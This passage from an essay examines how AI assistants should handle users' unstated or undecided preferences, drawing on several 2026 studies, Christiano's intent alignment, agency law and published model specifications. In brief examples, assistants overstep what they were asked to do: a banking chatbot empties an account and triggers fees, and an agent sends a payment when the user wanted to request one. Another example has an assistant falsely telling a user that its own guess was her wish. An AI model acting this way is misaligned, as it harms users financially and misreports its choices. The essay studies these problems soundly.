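| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Trained with patient user | 13.6 | 78.2 |
| Trained with impatient user | 18.2 | 76.4 |

Training made little difference when the assistant could not ask questions, so most of the improvement seems to come from better questions rather than better guesses. Practising with an impatient user gave no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users, where the assistant trained that way recovered 65.9 per cent and the other recovered 69.1 per cent. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop asking, they tended to stop too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average.

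The horse and buggy is an unexpressed detail for the simulated user, because it was in the caption before the assistant asked anything. The same is true of every detail that counts towards the score. Unformed details cannot count, because scoring requires a right answer that exists before the conversation begins.

Captions leave things out too. If the assistant asks about something the caption doesn't mention, such as the season, the simulated user has to say that it has no preference. M R and colleagues audited 667 answers to each trained assistant and found that the simulated user gave this reply 15 per cent of the time with one version and 17 per cent with the other. So the simulation treats whatever is missing from the caption as open, and the assistant fills it in with the most likely choice. Simulated users never form a new preference when asked, such as wanting to see the sign in snow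 after not having thought about the season.

The captions also describe photographs that already existed, so whoever wrote that the birds were sitting apart was reporting what the photograph showed. Someone who wanted a picture of a horse-and-buggy sign might not mind where the birds sat, or whether there were any. Yet the main score counts the birds as much as the horse. M R and colleagues also calculated a weighted score, which gave almost identical results, but its weights were a language model's estimates of how much each detail would change the image, not how much anyone would mind.

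### Seventy-six people copying photographs

The study with real users had 76 participants, who each completed six rounds, three with the untrained assistant and three with the version trained on patient users. In each round the participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for an image as close to it as possible. She then answered up to fifteen questions from the assistant, stopping whenever she liked, and the program generated one image at the end.

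Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, but its rounds took less time, 440 seconds compared with 534.

M R and colleagues measured how much closer the conversation brought the result to the target, using a similarity score calculated from numerical representations of texts and images. There was no recovery score because nobody had hidden a known list of details from these requests. The text moved closer to the photograph's caption by 0.035 with the trained assistant and by 0.018 with the untrained one. The generated image moved closer to the photograph by 0.016 and 0.0085, respectively. Training roughly doubled the gains, but they were small. M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score does not establish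 that users are more satisfied.

The study gives good evidence that people leave out things they could easily have said. Half of the opening requests had at least 74 words, and the photograph stayed on the screen, yet questions still improved the result. But the participants' task was to report what was in front of them. When one participant told the untrained assistant that she wasn't sure but thought it was maybe the left, she was presumably unsure what the photograph showed rather than what she wanted.

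The trained assistant often asked what the background should include. A person who has a photograph to copy can answer by looking at it, but otherwise she may have to make something up. M R and colleagues recognise that people who delegate a task may have uncertain or changing preferences, or may want the assistant to decide some things, and they call for experiments on these cases.

### More goals than the robot received

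Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, fix the answers in advance in a different way. In their example, a bank customer asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it immediately empties his current account and triggers overdraft fees. Under the definition they adopt, the goals in a request are misaligned with the user's true goals if some sequence of actions would achieve every goal in the request but miss a true one.

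Perhaps the customer always pays his rent by credit card and forgot to mention it, in which case the card is an unexpressed detail. But another customer who had never thought about which account the money would come from would be just as angry about the fees. The definition compares the request with a complete set of true goals, so it doesn't allow for a customer who hasn't yet decided how to pay.

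Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems in five standard planning domains for their experiments. In each problem, the human had two to six goals, and the researchers removed one to five of them from the robot's copy. In one example, the human wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand, but the robot's list contains only the first goal. The human also has some false beliefs about the starting position, and so expects the robot to follow a plan it can't carry out.

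A language model received the robot's goals, both descriptions of the starting position, and the human's plan, and had to list everything the human wanted. The plan helps because the true goals all hold in the final state the human expects. But that state also contains side effects that the human merely foresees, as Bratman foresaw missing the concert at his hotel, and the model has to separate these from the goals.

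None of the models asked any questions unless Sikes and Sreedharan told them to. In a second experiment, the models asked questions, and another language model, which had the list of true goals, answered for the human. The table shows how often two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, named every goal and nothing else. The instructions were worded the same in both conditions apart from the added answers, though the number of completed problems varied slightly.

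| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a lot in Blocksworld, but Qwen did worse with the answers than without them in four of the five domains. One likely reason is that Qwen more often added goals the human didn't have. In the Rovers domain, it did so in 5 per cent of its lists without answers and 34 per cent with them. Some of the answers it received were also wrong or confusing.

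Other answers were too helpful, because the simulated human often listed all of its goals. Sikes and Sreedharan admit that this partly defeated the purpose, since the model no longer had to infer anything. The simulated human also differs from the traveller with the cheap ticket, who couldn't have listed her view of overnight stops because she hadn't formed one.

### One intended sequence of actions

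A third team, She, Liang and Kang (2026), built a program to stop an AI agent before it acts on a guess. The program, described in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, checks each action the agent proposes against the user's request, the descriptions of the agent's tools, and what the agent has already done. It first checks whether the agent has chosen a suitable tool, so that the agent doesn't send Daniel 30 dollars when the user wanted to request 30 dollars from him. It then checks whether those sources support the details of the action. For example, a payment of 1,700 dollars passes if the user said that she owed two months' rent at 850 dollars a month.

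Finally, the program checks whether the request and its context support a different action just as well. If a user writes "handle it" about unpaid parking tickets, the agent could pay them, decline to pay, or ask what she wants. The program would therefore classify paying them as misaligned and block it.

She and colleagues call a request underspecified when it and its context don't uniquely determine "the intended action sequence". This assumes that there is one such sequence, but Bratman's intention to take a cab or a bus didn't specify which, and neither did the traveller's intention about her seat. She left the agent free to choose, and her message supports row 14 and row 15 equally. Yet on the definition as written, booking either seems to require an assumption about her that the agent has no right to make.

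For the overnight stop, however, the test gives a sensible result. If the traveller's message supports both tickets, the program should block the purchase, whether she has a settled view that she forgot to mention or no view at all. The program relies on the evidence available to the agent, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the two cases. But the test doesn't determine what kind of question the agent should ask her next.

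She and colleagues tested their program with 11 language models and compared it with simply asking a model whether each action was misaligned. One set of tests mostly contained cases where an agent had acted on incomplete information. Two of the researchers labelled the agent's conduct as aligned or misaligned, and they kept 148 misaligned cases and 34 aligned ones. The simple method missed 44.3 per cent of the misaligned cases, and the new program missed 2.1 per cent. In a second set, each task came with an expected sequence of actions. The simple method missed 32.4 per cent of the misaligned cases and interrupted 31.2 per cent of the successful runs, compared with 18.7 and 13.0 per cent for the new program.

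These are large improvements, but no user in either set said whether she had decided on the detail in question. The first set measures agreement with two careful readers about what a request supports, and the second measures agreement with a sequence that the benchmark's designers supplied.

### What 198 systems take for granted

Ram and colleagues looked for such assumptions across a much wider range of systems. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers published at eleven human-computer interaction venues between January 2016 and August 2026, and found 1,352 records. Two of the researchers read the titles and abstracts and agreed to exclude 977. They then read the remaining 375 papers in full, excluded 182, and added five they knew of from their own work, for a total of 198.

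The review included only systems for open-ended creative tasks such as writing, coding and design, so the results may not carry over to assistants that book flights. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 50 papers, discussed their disagreements, and split the rest between them.

Ram and colleagues call open details "underconstrained", unexpressed ones "underexpressed" and unformed ones "indeterminate". They link each kind to typical ways of dealing with it.

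| What the system assumes | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The detail is open | Fills in a default that the user can change, offers controls for adjusting it, or revises a guess as evidence comes in | Choosing the volume of a new sound |
| The detail is unexpressed | Proposes an interpretation to confirm or correct, offers a few options to pick from, accepts an example, or asks narrowing questions | Letting a parent show what counts as a toddler getting into mischief |
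| The detail is unformed | Asks open-ended questions, proposes candidates, or builds each round of options on the last choice | Turning a vague worry about health into a planned self-experiment |

They do not count each kind separately, but report that open and unformed details together make up a large part of the corpus. If so, the experiments on hidden captions and hidden goals focus on a kind of gap that is not the main one addressed by the systems in the review. Almost none of these systems distinguishes a tentative preference from a firm intention; they act on whatever the user communicates.

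None of this shows how often users have left a detail open or unformed. Ram and colleagues coded the intent that each system is built to handle, because a description of a system can't show what its users had in mind. For example, one system writes four dialogues for a teacher, who picks the one closest to what she already meant to teach. This design is for a teacher who already has a plan, but a teacher without one could pick a dialogue just as easily, and her click would look the same.

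### Details left open without a thought

Ram and colleagues say that a detail is underconstrained because users left it open, "whether deliberately or without considering it". Their example is Sonora, a system that builds three-dimensional sound scenes. If a user tells it to add a sound but doesn't mention the volume or position, Sonora chooses them.

Suppose a user is making a quiet beach scene and asks for a barking dog. She has never considered where the dog should be, and Sonora puts it a few metres to her left. If she would be equally happy with the dog behind her or far down the beach, its position is open. But she may find that a dog so close makes her tense, and want it in the distance as soon as she hears the alternative. By Ram and colleagues' definitions, the position is then indeterminate, because she was not indifferent and she settles it during the conversation.

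So we can't decide the matter just from the fact that she didn't consider the position. She may even have settled the position already, if she keeps sudden noises at a distance in every scene she makes.

A better test is whether she would accept any reasonable position. The detail is open if she rejects only options that fail to give her what she asked for, and unformed if she rejects some that fit everything she asked for. For example, she would reject a bark loud enough to hurt her ears, but that doesn't show that the volume was unformed. A painful noise fails to give her the quiet beach she asked for, much as a hamburger in a block of plastic fails to give the customer her lunch. The test can still be hard to apply, since her reaction may depend on which position she hears first.

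Ram and colleagues could fairly defend the label for Sonora by replying that Sonora treats the position as open, and that their coding is meant to record only this. But they also observe that systems which fill in defaults usually help to shape the user's intent, sometimes without her noticing. If any position would have satisfied her, choosing one wouldn't have shaped her intent. The observation makes more sense if some of the details these systems treat as open are unformed.

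### Scoring a user who had not decided

Suppose a woman wants a picture of the horse-and-buggy sign for her uncle's birthday card and has no photograph to copy. She has decided on the horse and buggy, the direction they face, and a blue sky. She has never thought about the other five details that M R and colleagues hid. The trained assistant asks her eight good questions. She answers each on the spot, and all eight answers appear in the final description.

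If we score the description against her answers, the assistant gets 8 out of 8, having recovered three decisions and prompted her to make five new ones. If it had suggested a bare tree before a leafy one, she might have chosen the bare tree, and the score would have been the same. If we score the description against the original caption instead, the assistant loses a point whenever she chooses something that wasn't in the photograph, even though she is the one who wants the picture.

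A high recovery score is therefore good evidence that an assistant can find existing answers in few questions. That skill may well help the woman with the birthday card, since questions about important parts of a picture also give her a good occasion to decide what she wants. But the score can't show that the assistant discovered her intentions about the other five details, because she had none until it asked.

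Asking her afterwards which details she had already decided may not help. Ram and colleagues warn that people who work with such systems can come to believe that a suggestion was their own idea. Researchers could ask her to write down her decisions before she starts, but writing the list might make her think about the tree for the first time. They could reduce that problem by asking only half of the users for a list and varying the order of the options between users. For details not on her list, researchers would do better to find out whether she likes the picture and would make the same choices the next day.

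## An AI assistant told to do what its principal intends

The woman with the birthday card could decide where the tree went when the assistant asked her. The traveller's assistant may not be able to ask, because the traveller could be in a meeting with her phone off while the last seats sell. It then has to act on her intentions even though they are incomplete.

AI researchers often call what they want from such an assistant "intent alignment". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known definition in 2018. He repeated it on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want. The "intent" is therefore the AI's. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned on this definition if it was trying to get her what she wanted. Christiano also expects an aligned assistant to decide sensibly when to ask,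 by weighing how much the choice matters to her, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

This works for fruit because she already prefers oranges, so the assistant can be right or wrong about her preference. The traveller, though, may have no view on overnight stops. The assistant could be 90 per cent sure that she would refuse the cheap ticket if asked, but it would be predicting her reply, not identifying something she has already decided. By "what she wants", Christiano means some idealisation of her wants, which he admits is even harder to define than "trying".

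The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes an AI that does what a person intends from one that does what she would want if she were rational and informed. Suppose the traveller has no intention about stops, but with full information she would take the 190-euro ticket, because the airport hotel is quiet and she has a good use for the 150 euros she would save. An assistant that follows her informed wants should buy that ticket, while one that follows only her intentions has no reason to prefer either ticket. Now suppose she has firmly decided to sleep at home on Sunday. With full information she might still prefer the cheaper ticket, but an assistant that bought it would go against her intention.

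### Can an assistant stop at intentions?

One argument against intent alignment is that an AI can't serve people's intentions without being drawn into serving something much grander. Every instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous in some way. Someone who tells an AI to make a processor faster hasn't specified how much faster, or what they would give up for the speed. The AI can ask, but the reply will also be in ordinary language and may be ambiguous in a new way, so the AI must eventually use its own judgement.

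The AI will also find unforeseen conflicts between instructions. To resolve them as people would wish, it has to know how they would trade one aim against another, and which of their passing wants they would stand by after reflection. An AI that works this out is serving something like their coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. If the AI stops short of that, the argument goes, it will eventually guess wrong about what they wanted in some unforeseen case, and a very powerful AI could do great damage that way.

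A defender of intent alignment can reply by narrowing the aim. People have few long-term intentions, so the AI would follow only their short-term instructions, as they meant them, and only where they meant something definite. It could also check its understanding with them before doing anything important.

This reply keeps the assistant from inventing intentions, but gives it no guidance where the traveller has none. She does intend to fly home on Sunday, which requires one ticket or the other, so buying neither could leave her stranded. The assistant can ask her which to buy, but if she can't answer, it needs some rule for choosing on her behalf other than following her intentions. So "do what she intends" is an incomplete guide, but it isn't incoherent, just as Bratman's plan to fly home was coherent before he had chosen between a cab and a bus.

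The argument for idealised values also rests on an exaggerated view of the gaps in what people intend. The hotel clerk could rule out the seven o'clock bus with a timetable and some knowledge of Bratman's plans, without a theory of what Bratman would want after long reflection. Other gaps, such as which row to book, don't need a correct answer because the traveller will be happy in any row. The assistant also doesn't have to keep asking questions for ever. If she says she doesn't mind an overnight stop when the ticket is "much cheaper", the assistant can tell her that the stop saves 150 euros and ask which ticket she wants, and she can choose without defining "much".

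The argument has more force when a person's plans conflict. Suppose the traveller has promised her employer to keep her flights under 600 euros in total. The direct flight back would bring the total to 640 euros. The cheap one would bring it to 490, but she would miss the meeting she has to open on Monday. She can't keep both commitments, and her plans don't determine which she should break. An AI that managed a company for a year would face many such conflicts, and its principals could not settle them all in advance. Idealising their wants may not produce an answer either, because they might have chosen either way, like the theatre-goer's brother, and the answer might depend on how we idealised them.

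Even an assistant that only follows short-term instructions needs to know a good deal about its principal. If a thief takes the traveller's phone and tells the assistant to book a flight to Brazil, a good assistant should suspect that the message isn't hers, which it can do only if it already knows something about her. Using that knowledge to work out who is writing, or what she means, doesn't entitle the assistant to serve her deeper values by deciding what she ought to have asked for.

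### What could rule out the cheap ticket

The traveller has made no decision about overnight stops, but her calendar may still rule out the cheap ticket. If she has to open a meeting at nine and the flight lands at ten, the arrival time rules it out. She could take a flight with the same overnight stop if it landed at six. So we can credit her with an intention to be at the meeting without supposing that she has one about stops.

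Whether her plans exclude the cheap flight depends on the details of the meeting. If her colleagues move it to half past ten and hold it by video, she could join from the airport, and the cheap flight would fit her plans. The calendar may also be wrong. If she moved the meeting to Tuesday in a phone call and never changed the entry, her plans no longer exclude the cheap flight, though the assistant has good reason to think they do.

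A policy could rule out the stop, such as a rule against spending a night in transit when she could be at home. But she might have a policy that favours the cheap ticket. Suppose she always buys the lowest fare when she is paying, and adopted this rule when the worst consequence was a two-hour wait in Brussels. Taken literally, the rule covers the overnight stop, but it may be unclear whether she meant it to, just as it was unclear whether the policy of one glass of wine covered the last night of a holiday. If she once took a night bus to save 40 euros and recommended it to a friend, she probably did. If no earlier journey tested the rule, she may have no intention about overnight stops for the assistant to find.

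Even without a meeting or a policy, she may have asked for more than a departure on Sunday. On a two-hour route, people who ask for a flight home on Sunday nearly always expect to sleep at home that night. If she was relying on that expectation when she wrote, she intends to be home on Sunday night, and the cheap ticket doesn't satisfy her request, just as the hamburger in plastic didn't satisfy the customer's order.

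Now suppose she is in Auckland and lives in Madrid. The journey takes about a day or longer, and nobody who asks for a Sunday flight on that route expects to sleep at home on Sunday. With the same message, the shared background then doesn't settle whether she would accept an overnight stop. Her own habits can override that background. If she has booked twenty short trips through the assistant and chosen an overnight stop on twelve of them, the assistant would be wrong to rely on what most travellers expect.

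The assistant could also try to predict what she would have said. If she would refuse the stop whether the assistant mentioned the fare or the arrival time first, and whether it asked on Thursday or Saturday, that is a good reason to buy the direct flight. Her consistency may even be a sign that she has already decided the matter, though a lifelong dislike of airports could make her just as consistent without any decision.

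But her answer might depend on how the assistant phrased the question. If it told her that she could save 150 euros by spending a night at a hotel on the way, she would take the cheap ticket. If it told her that the cheap ticket meant waking up at an airport on Monday instead of in her own bed, she would take the direct one. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither is the obvious way to ask.

Suppose that this is true of her, that her Monday is free, that she has no relevant policy, and that travellers on her route often buy both kinds of ticket. Then she has no intention about the stop, and what she would have said doesn't favour either ticket. Even an assistant that had read her diary and every message she ever wrote would not find the answer, because she is settled on flying home on Sunday but not on how.

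### "You intended this" and "I chose this for you"

The assistant may still have to buy a ticket. If the airline lets it hold a seat, it can wait for her answer. Otherwise it can compare what she stands to lose with each flight. Suppose, for illustration, that half the people in her position would pay 400 euros to avoid a night in transit and the other half would pay only 50. Avoiding the night is then worth 225 euros to them on average, and the direct flight costs only 150 euros more, so the assistant does better to buy the direct flight. Asking is better still. Those who mind the night more would pay the extra 150 euros, and the others would put up with a night they would pay 50 euros to avoid. The average loss falls from 150 euros to 100, plus the moment spent reading a message.

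This calculation can justify a choice, but it doesn't establish that the traveller intended to fly direct. What the assistant can truthfully tell her depends on which version of the story is true.

| The traveller's situation | What the assistant can truthfully tell her |
|---|---|
| She is settled on opening a meeting at nine | "The cheaper flight would have made you miss your meeting." |
| She has a policy of never spending a night in transit if she can be at home | "I kept to your rule about nights in transit." |
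| She asked for a flight on a two-hour route, expecting to sleep at home | "The cheaper flight wouldn't have got you home on Sunday." |
| None of these holds, and her answer would depend on how the assistant asked | "You hadn't decided about stops, so I chose the direct flight. It cost 150 euros more." |

The assistant will often be unsure which case applies, and it should admit when it is guessing. Suppose it writes "I've booked the direct flight, as you wanted" to a traveller who had no view. She may believe it, and if she would rather have saved the 150 euros, objecting will look like changing her mind, even though she is deciding for the first time. If the assistant writes "I chose the direct flight" instead, she can object more easily.

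The wording matters more if the assistant keeps notes about her. Suppose it guesses that she prefers direct flights and records this as her preference. The next month it reads the note, books another direct flight and adds that booking to the notes. After ten trips she appears from the notes to have a firm habit, although she has never made a decision about stops and the assistant has been relying on its original guess.

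The assistant can also make the opposite mistake. If she does have a policy of sleeping at home and the assistant presents the direct flight as its own idea, it invites her to reconsider a question she had settled so that she wouldn't have to think about it again.

### Authority in agency law

Lawyers have long had to decide what one person may do for another without detailed instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often cite but don't have to follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. An AI assistant isn't an agent in this sense because the definition requires two persons, but the Restatement's rule about what an agent may do suits the assistant's position well.

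That rule is section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, reproduces and explains. An agent has authority to do what the principal's "manifestations" to him designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives. A manifestation is something she says or does that conveys what she wants. The agent's authority depends on how he reasonably understands her manifestations and objectives when he decides how to act. If he knows what she means by her words, he must follow that meaning. Otherwise, he must interpret them as a reasonable person in his position would, given the circumstances he is aware of and his duty of loyalty to her.

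For example, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the owner's behalf, even if neither of them mentioned it. In another of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books for him. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, because that is how people buy such things. But the seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, who has added a clause sending Paul's claims about the bullying to arbitration instead of court. Adam has no authority to agree to that. Paul never thought about such a clause, but the rule doesn't require anyone to work out what he would have thought, because no reasonable person would take a request to buy books as permission to give up an unrelated right.

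The line is harder to draw when the unexpected terms concern the purchase itself. *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2018) describes a case in which homeowners' roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles that came with contract terms on the packaging. The homeowners may well never have thought about those terms, but the court held them to the contract.

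Suppose the traveller had sent her message to a human travel agent. On the two-hour route, he should understand that she wants to be home on Sunday night, so he has no authority to buy the ticket with the overnight stop. He does have that authority if he knows that by "on Sunday" she means any flight that takes off on Sunday, and that she cares only about the fare. If she mentions on Friday that she must be at work early on Monday, he can no longer rely on how he understood her on Thursday.

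In all these versions, the agent's legal authority depends on what he had reason to believe, so it can be determined even if the client has no intention about stops. If she has one and keeps it to herself, the agent may have authority to act against it. Suppose another client was once stranded in Frankfurt for two days, resolved never to change planes there again, and told nobody. An agent who books her through Frankfurt in good faith acts within his authority, even though the booking goes against her intention.

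This makes the legal rule a good model for an assistant, which also has only evidence to go on. But if the evidence supports both tickets equally, a reasonable agent who can reach his client will ask her.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Two large AI developers have published standards for how they want their models to handle unstated wishes. Both admit that their models don't always meet these standards.

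*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks the company's assistant Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want. Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and to the final goals behind them. For example, someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them.

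Anthropic also wants Claude to respect "background desiderata", unstated standards that a user might not mention even if asked about her goals. A programmer who asks for help probably doesn't want her code back in a different programming language. These standards resemble what the hamburger customer took for granted. Asking won't always reveal them, because a traveller might describe her goals at length without mentioning that she expects to sleep at home.

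Claude is also supposed to consider the user's long-term wellbeing, which brings in a little of Gabriel's standard of what she would want if she were rational and informed. But Anthropic adds that users have the right to decide matters within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it her way. Similarly, it could warn the traveller that she will be tired on Monday, but it should buy the cheap ticket if she still wants it. Claude also shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

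OpenAI gives its models a more explicit default. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) tells them to consider the intent and context behind an instruction, including the user's history if they have it. Otherwise they should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. Its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules, but both revisions included minor edits that the notes don't itemise.

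In agency law, the reasonable person of section 2.02 stands in the agent's place and interprets what this particular principal has conveyed, whereas OpenAI's reasonable person stands in for the user and supplies preferences that she may not have. The two approaches will often lead to the same ticket, because OpenAI's default gives way to evidence about the individual, and a reasonable travel agent who knows nothing about a client will assume that she is like other people. But an average can mislead, as in the invented figures, where travellers would pay up to 225 euros on average to avoid the stop, but no actual traveller has exactly that limit.

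For tasks with real consequences, OpenAI wants the assistant and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must check with the user. The assistant must keep to this scope even if exceeding it seems best for the user, so it could not swap the theatre-goer's ticket for a better evening.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles the overnight stop example. A user asks the assistant to plan a business trip from San Francisco to London and tells it to go ahead and book everything. Before booking, the assistant lists its plans, including a $4,000 budget, and writes "I'll assume you prefer non-stop." It then asks whether the user has any corrections or other preferences.

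This is a good way to present a guess, because the user can see that the assistant has supplied the preference. But a user who has never thought about stops needs to know what flying non-stop would cost him. The assistant's list doesn't include that, and he may simply approve the list. OpenAI recognizes a related danger, that people who have to confirm too many trivial actions will get used to approving everything.

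OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. That covers both a traveller who forgot to mention her rule about sleeping at home and one who has no view.

If neither traveller can be reached, OpenAI advises the assistant to err on the side of caution and limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. A refundable ticket for the direct flight would do this for both of them. The traveller with the rule would get home on Sunday as she intended, and the one without a view could still decide after her meeting that she would rather have the 150 euros.
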